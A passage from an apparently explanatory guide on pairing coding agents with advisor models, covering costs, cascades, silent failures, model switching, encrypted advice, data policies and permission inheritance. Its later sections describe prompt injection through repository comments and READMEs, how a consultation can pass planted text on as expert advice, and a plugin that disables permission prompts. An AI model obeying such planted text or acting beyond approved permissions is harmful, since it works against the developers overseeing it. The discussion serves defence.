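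ARIA has nearly the lowest cost per solved task, but a team that values a fixed bug at more than a few dollars is better off running Pro for the whole job, unless Pro is too slow or reaches a usage limit. Compared with Flash alone, ARIA solved 15 more tasks for an extra $10.61, or $0.71 each. Switching from ARIA to Pro throughout would solve another seven for $23.81 more, or $3.40 each. Most bugs that a developer would bother to hand to an agent are worth that much.

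Consulting the stronger model less often to save money also worked badly. Sowietzki and colleagues recalculated ARIA's policy with a higher penalty for each consultation, which lowered the average from 2.78 calls per task to 1.55. This saved $5.46, but the agent solved about nine fewer tasks out of 50, a saving of about $0.58 per lost task.

These costs cover only the test runs. If the roughly 150 training attempts cost as much per task as the tests did, they would add about $66. A team that saves $12.86 per 50 tasks compared with the random mix would recover that after about 260 tasks.

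### Handing over after a time limit

A simpler system lets the small model try first and gives the whole task to the large one if the attempt fails or takes too long. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) simulates this using recordings of two open-weight models, GLM-4.7-Flash and the much larger GLM-4.7, each working alone on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It measures compute in GPU-hours, the running time multiplied by the number of GPUs in use.

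| Arrangement | Solved | GPU-hours | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 71.2% | 2,585 | 41.6 minutes |
| Small model first, two-hour limit | 73.4% | 2,160 | 84.5 minutes |

The cascade used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours but took twice as long. With a 30-minute limit, it took 65.5 minutes per task. A simulated router that was given each task's true difficulty saved only slightly more GPU-hours, 17.9%. Most of the benefit came from easy tasks, where the cascade cut GPU-hours by a third. On hard tasks, which would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, the small model solved 2% and the large one 36%. Trying the small model first on hard tasks is almost always a waste, and many race conditions probably fall into this group.

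The simulation also switched to the large model whenever the small model's patch failed the benchmark's own tests, which a developer fixing a new bug wouldn't have. With the job-claiming bug, a useless patch would usually pass 50 runs well within the time limit, so nothing would trigger a handover. AutoMix's poor result shows how expensive escalation can become when the system relies on a model's check of its own work.

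The answer key might also explain why the cascade solved more tasks than the large model alone, since it gave difficult tasks a second graded attempt. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the large model sometimes overcomplicated a fix that the small one kept simple, but caution that each model attempted each task only once.

After a handover, the large model started again from the original task, without the small model's edits or log. KC and Budathoki found that an agent with the full log of earlier work finished in fewer than half as many events. A cascade that passed the log on might therefore save more than 16.4% and would be closer to a consultation.

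### When the strong model plans

Another option is to have the strong model plan and a cheaper one carry out the plan. Anthropic reports that on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, a system with Fable 5 as planner and several Sonnet 5 workers reached 96% of Fable 5's score for 46% of the cost. We can't tell from these figures whether planning is better value than advising, because Anthropic's result for Fable as an advisor comes from a coding benchmark.

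A strong planner did badly in another experiment. In *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026) tested all 81 pairings of nine models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. In each pairing, a planner passed the work to a solver, which had search tools. With Claude Opus 4.6 as planner, accuracy was about 32% whichever model was the solver, including 31.7% when Opus was both planner and solver. The best pair, with the small model Ministral 3 8B as planner and Opus as solver, reached 74.3%.

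The cause was Opus's tendency to answer the question from memory instead of passing it on, not the weakness of the solvers. In seven of its nine pairings, the logs show that the solver never ran. Ministral passed questions on more reliably, so the solver got to search. *Fable 5 Is Expensive, but Anthropic Published the Cost-Saving Answer* argues that Anthropic's advisor avoids this problem because it has no tools and can't take over the task. The advisor can still give a hasty answer from memory, but the main agent can then read the code and run the tests.

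Another experiment by Hua and colleagues is closer to a consultation. On 200 math problems, one model answered and another criticized the answer, with up to three retries. When Opus answered, accuracy varied by at most 2.9 points across critics ranging from Ministral to Opus itself. There was little room for improvement, since the best pair got 98.8% right.

Anthropic's advisor helps less as the two models get closer in ability, but each call costs the same. *Optimizing for cost and intelligence* reports measurements of this decline. Anthropic still suggests having a second Opus review the first when the stakes are high enough to justify the cost of an independent check.

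## What goes wrong when work passes between providers

The cost figures so far assume that the second model answers and is the one the team chose. But the call can fail, or another model can answer instead, without anyone noticing. Some of the problems below, such as conflicting data policies, arise only when two companies are involved. Others also happen when one company supplies both models, because a consultation is still a separate request with its own limits and permissions.

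### Advice that never arrives

When a call to Anthropic's advisor fails, the request as a whole still succeeds, so a session can finish without advice and look normal. The call may fail because the advisor is overloaded, the transcript is too long, the call times out, or the team has reached its rate limit. Anthropic counts advisor calls against the same limit as a team's direct requests to the advisor model, so a large batch job on Opus can use up the allowance that a coding agent needs to consult Opus.

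A transcript is most likely to be too long near the end of a session. More than half of ARIA's calls on coding tasks came just before delivery, so a call that fails for this reason may well be the final check of a patch. If the patch has passed 50 runs, the main agent will probably report success even without that check.

Claude Code shows a line on screen when a call fails, but somebody has to be watching. Other causes leave less trace, according to Anthropic:

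| Cause | What the user sees | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor is overloaded or rate-limited | "Advisor unavailable" with an error code | Ask for another consultation |
| The advisor ranks below the main model | A notification | Choose a stronger advisor |
| The API refuses the pair of models | No error and no advice | Choose another advisor, then clear or compact the conversation |
| A setting such as `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` blocks the feature | No notice that the advisor is on | Remove the setting |
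| A background session starts with an unsupported advisor | A session without an advisor | Check the pair before launching |

In *Claude Code's Hidden Advisor Tool*, Schmalbach describes two such failures from when the advisor was still behind an experimental switch. With Haiku 4.5 as the main model, Claude Code skipped the advisor and gave the reason only in its debug log. With Sonnet as the main model, the setting `opus` selected Opus 4.7, which returned "overloaded", and the advisor worked only after Schmalbach asked for Opus 4.6 by name. Claude Code now accepts Haiku 4.5 as a main model, so at least the first failure has been fixed.

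Developers who build their own agent on Anthropic's API can also lose advice. The server sometimes ends a response while an advisor call is pending and marks the turn as paused. The advisor then runs only after the developer's program sends the conversation back. A program that treats every finished response as the end of the turn will drop the call.

Failures can be much more obvious when the two models come from different companies. Pydantic's *Advisor* guide describes an advisor feature for Pydantic AI, a library for building agents. If the models have different providers, the library sends the second one a separate request, and a login or provider error can stop the whole run. This is annoying in a long unattended session, but it makes clear that the review didn't finish. A compromise would be to retry the call once or twice, then let the agent finish and label the result as unreviewed.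 The program can apply this label without a model's help by checking whether any advice arrived after the last edit.

Silent failures also distort a team's own measurements. Suppose an advisor would help an agent solve 12 more tasks out of 100, but a random quarter of the sessions run without it. The team will measure a gain of 9 and may decide that the advisor isn't worth its price.

### Models that change under the same name

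Most users choose a model in Claude Code by a short name such as `sonnet`. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the model behind that name depends on which company's servers the request goes to:

| Service | `opus` | `sonnet` |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
| Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
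| Microsoft Foundry | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 |

Two developers with identical settings can therefore get different results on the same bug. In Claude Code, the advisor works only through the Anthropic API, but developers who call the advisor tool directly can also use it on Claude Platform on AWS and on a Google Cloud service that Anthropic manages. Anthropic's June 2026 documentation didn't yet list the Google service.

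Upgrading the main model can also break a pair that used to work. Suppose a team pairs Sonnet 5 with Opus 4.8, an advisor whose advice developers can read. If the team upgrades the main model to Sonnet 5.5, Claude Code ranks Opus 4.8 below the new model and stops attaching the advisor. The API instead rejects a request that contains an invalid pair.

Claude Code can also switch models mid-session. If the main model is overloaded, Claude Code tries up to three backups that the user has listed, shows a notice, and returns to the original model at the user's next message. If a safety classifier flags a request to Opus 5.5 as a cybersecurity matter, Claude Code reruns it on Opus 4.8 and stays on that model until the user switches back. The effort level carries over, so a session at Opus 5.5's default of medium continues at medium, although Opus 4.8 normally runs at high.

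This could easily affect work on race conditions, since some are security holes, like the SpiderMonkey bug that let the engine skip a safety check. Claude Code sends some information about the project with the first request, and that alone can trigger the classifier, even if the user doesn't ask about security. Work on language models is another trigger. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes classifiers for frontier model development that move a request from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5.

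By default, a sub-agent switches in the same way while the main session stays on its original model. If the user has chosen to approve each switch, the sub-agent fails instead, because Claude Code doesn't pause it to ask. The main agent then has to decide what to do about the unfinished work. Developers who use the API can choose the substitute model by naming it in the request, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows.

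In Amp, an automatic update can undo the user's choice of second model, because the model is named in the oracle plugin's file and Amp warns that these updates replace that file.

A team can make its results easier to repeat by using full model names and recording which model answered. Claude Code's structured output has a `modelUsage` field for this. Even a full name stops working when the provider retires the model. The advisor tool has an error code for an unavailable model, but the main agent carries on without advice after that error too, so the team's log should also record which model it requested.

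### Advice that developers can't read

When the newest Opus model is the advisor, the developer's program receives its advice encrypted and has to send it back unchanged with the next request so that Anthropic's server can decrypt it for the main agent's model. If the main agent then moves a lock and the code it's debugging starts to deadlock, the developer can't tell whether the advisor recommended that change or the main agent misunderstood the recommendation, because the developer can't read the advice.

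Codex has had a similar problem with instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that since early June 2026, the session history has shown an unreadable string in place of the task that the main agent gives a sub-agent. Encryption was compulsory for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but the smaller Luna still used readable text. Some developers also found that the sub-agent couldn't decrypt its instructions, sometimes even when both agents ran on the same model. OpenAI hasn't explained the change. The Decoder suggests that the company may want to keep competitors from training on the messages, or may just be protecting privacy.

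Anthropic encrypts the answer a consulted model returns, while OpenAI encrypts the question sent to it. Vaughan (2026), in *Multi Agent Auditability Gap*, explains why a hidden question makes debugging harder. Suppose a main agent starts three sub-agents to change how a program handles logins, and the one in charge of unit tests breaks the test suite. The main agent may have asked it to update the tests or to rewrite them completely. Without the instruction, the developer can't tell which agent made the mistake. If the agents were fixing a race condition instead, the missing instruction might have contained a false theory about the bug.

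Calls between companies can be easier to inspect. When Claude Code calls Codex through OpenAI's plugin, the request is ordinary text in a shell command, and the answer returns as ordinary output. Any instructions that Codex then gives its own sub-agents may still be encrypted.

Much of a consultation remains visible even when the advice is encrypted. For each call to Anthropic's advisor, a program can log:

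- the time of the call and its position in the transcript
- the advisor model and the number of tokens it read and wrote
- the error code, if the call failed
- whether the advisor ran out of tokens, if the developer has set a limit
- the main agent's text, edits and test results before and after the call

The length of the advisor's answer is a weak clue to its content, and the agent's next edits are a better one. But if the agent called the advisor just before delivery and then changed nothing, either the advisor approved the patch or the agent ignored an objection. To tell which, a team could ask the agent to write a line after each call saying what it will change and why. This gives only the agent's version of the advice, which may be wrong. For a race condition, the agent should name the ordering it now suspects, because the team can test that claim without knowing exactly what the advisor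 wrote.

An advisor that returns plain text, such as Opus 4.8, avoids the problem. Opus 4.8 can advise Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5, but not Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. A team using Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 can change its main model, or call a second model from its own code and save both sides of the exchange.

### Code under two data policies

A team that uses one company's model to advise another's sends code to both companies. How much the second company receives depends on the design. In Pydantic AI, a second model from another provider receives only the question the main agent writes, unless the developer forwards the history. A full history contains every file the agent has opened and every log it has printed, which may include passwords or customer records. A short brief with the relevant code and failure counts exposes far less.

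The library also has a `native` setting for teams that need the consultation to stay with the main agent's provider. With this setting, the call fails if the provider's built-in advisor isn't available. The default `auto` mode sends a separate request instead, so a developer who changes the main model could unintentionally start sending code to a second company.

Data retention rules can prevent a company from using a model at all. Some companies have a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic, which means it doesn't store their prompts or responses, but its most capable models are excluded. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 among the models for which it keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days, because some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests. The rule also applies when customers use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An organization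 with zero retention gets an error when it calls Fable 5, as Anthropic's *API and data retention* shows.

Fable is not eligible for zero retention when it serves as the advisor. This is easy to overlook during setup because Anthropic lists the advisor tool itself as eligible. If an organization has turned on Anthropic's safeguards for medical records, the API rejects any request that includes the advisor tool, whichever model it uses.

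A company that can't accept retention can choose Opus 5.5, which isn't on the list, as its advisor. Otherwise, an administrator can create a separate workspace with 30-day retention and keep the zero-retention agreement elsewhere. Amp gives the same instructions to customers who want to use Fable with their own Anthropic key. But when Fable is the advisor, it reads the whole transcript, so the 30-day retention also applies to code that the main agent read on a cheaper model.

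Anthropic is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a company keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage. Until it is fully available, some customers can get temporary permission to use Fable with zero retention. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. A team that combines the two companies' models has to check both policies, and recheck them when either model changes.

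### A second agent with wider permissions

Codex has three access levels: read-only, writing inside the project, and unrestricted. It enforces them with a sandbox, a set of restrictions on the commands the agent runs. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, the middle level, workspace, also allows writing to the system's temporary folders.

When a Codex agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent inherits the current sandbox. A user can define a reviewer as read-only, but OpenAI says that Codex also passes on any permissions the user has changed during the session, even if the sub-agent's own file sets different defaults. If the user has lifted all restrictions with the `--yolo` option, a reviewer that was meant to be read-only may be able to edit the code. A sub-agent can also have too few permissions. In an unattended run, an action that needs fresh approval fails, and the main agent gets the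 error.

This inheritance works only within Codex. When Claude Code calls Codex through the plugin, Codex runs with its own settings and can edit files by default. A user who has set Claude Code to ask before each edit could approve one harmless-looking command that starts Codex, which then makes twenty edits. *cc plugin codex*, a small open-source plugin for calls in the other direction, turns off Claude's permission prompts when Codex gives Claude something to implement. The reason given in its documentation is that the Codex session is already responsible for the task. The user who approved that session may not have expected the prompts to be off.

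The opposite mismatch is less dangerous but can waste an expensive call. In July 2026, the GitHub user mvanhorn (*fix*, 2026) proposed a correction to OpenAI's plugin because tasks that should have had write access were silently running as read-only. With this bug, Codex could have found where the lock belonged but been unable to add it.

Setting the permission level on every call is safer than relying on defaults. Read-only access suits a diagnosis, but it may block a test that the second model needs to run. Go's test command, for example, writes a compiled program to a temporary folder. To run such tests, the second agent needs workspace-level access, preferably in a separate copy of the project.

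### Instructions hidden in the repository

Wide permissions are riskier when an agent reads files that a stranger may have written. A comment or README can contain text that looks like an instruction, and a model may follow it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) bases trust on where the text came from. When a developer starts a session, the agent can trust the developer's request, the configured system prompt and the user's private settings. It shouldn't trust anything from the repository or from a command's output, including project settings that any contributor can change.

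A consultation can make untrusted text look trustworthy. The main agent may copy a sentence from an untrusted file into its brief, and the second model then treats it as part of the main agent's request. If the second model repeats the sentence in its answer, the main agent receives it as expert advice, and Anthropic's prompt includes an instruction to give that advice "serious weight". Neither agent can easily tell that the sentence came from an untrusted file. The risk is greater if the second model is a complete agent that can run commands.

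*Beyond the Payload* (2026) measured how often attacks using planted text of this kind succeeded against coding agents and how often the agents raised an alert. To make the tests realistic, the researchers collected more than 1,200 prompts that people had used with coding agents and sorted them into typical styles. The user's side of the session, including the type of task and the wording of the request, affected how vulnerable the agent was. In a consultation the main agent often writes the request, so its wording may matter too. But the study tested agents one at a time, and nobody seems to have measured how often planted text passes from one coding agent to another.

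Ordinary bad code can spread without an attacker. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), five models filled in missing parts of C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was insecure. When that code was insecure, the models' scores for secure code fell by 25% to 49%, with an average of 35%. In another setting, the average drop was only 3.4%, so the effect depends heavily on the task. A second model that reads the same repository may be influenced in the same way. If five other functions lock the check and the claim separately, both models may take that for the project's normal style.

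Better prompts can't fully protect against planted instructions, because the model reads trusted and untrusted text together. *Authority Is Not a String* therefore proposes that the surrounding program treat every tool call as a request from an untrusted source and check it against permissions stored outside the conversation. With two agents, both programs need to do this, and each should treat the other agent's answer as untrusted text. Amp is more permissive by default. Amp's *Tools* states that the agent runs tools without asking for approval, and suggests a custom policy or an isolated environment for people who often work with untrusted sources.

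### Two agents editing the same files

OpenAI recommends parallel agents mainly for reading and advises more care when several agents edit code at once. Two agents can overwrite each other's work even if each one behaves sensibly:

| Step | Main agent | Second agent | `claim.go` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the file | | Original |
| 2 | | Reads the file | Original |
| 3 | | Saves a correct lock | Fixed |
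| 4 | Saves its own copy with a new log line | | Original plus a log line |

The fix is gone, and neither agent gets an error. This is a race condition with the same cause as the job-claiming bug, since the main agent acts on an outdated check. Some editing tools prevent it by refusing to save a file that has changed since the agent read it, but an agent that edits through a shell command can bypass that protection.

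Edits can also spoil a measurement without overwriting anything. If the second agent changes `claim.go` halfway through a batch of 600 separate test runs, the failure count mixes results from two versions of the program, and a patch could look half or twice as good as it is.

Separate worktrees prevent both problems. A worktree is an extra working folder attached to the same Git repository, with its own files and its own branch. This command creates one:

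```text
git worktree add -b second-opinion ../second-opinion
```

The second agent works in the new folder and the main agent stays in the old one. When both have committed their changes, the main agent merges the branches. If the agents changed the same lines in different ways, Git reports a conflict instead of silently keeping one version.

The new folder starts from the last commit, so it doesn't contain the main agent's uncommitted experiments. If the second agent needs to examine the patch that splits the lock, the main agent has to commit that patch first. Local settings and installed packages that Git doesn't track are also missing, and the second agent may need to set them up before the tests will run.

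Worktrees separate only files. If both agents run tests against the same database or network port, the tests can interfere with each other and fail intermittently for reasons unrelated to the bug. Giving each agent its own container and database avoids this.

A clean merge can still bring the race condition back. One agent might put a single lock around the check and the claim, while the other adds a function in a different file that resets `job.owner` without taking the lock. Git reports no conflict because the edits don't overlap. The main agent therefore has to repeat the full set of test runs on the merged code, since the earlier runs tested each folder's version separately. For most hard bugs, it is simpler to let the second model diagnose the problem and leave all the editing to the main agent.
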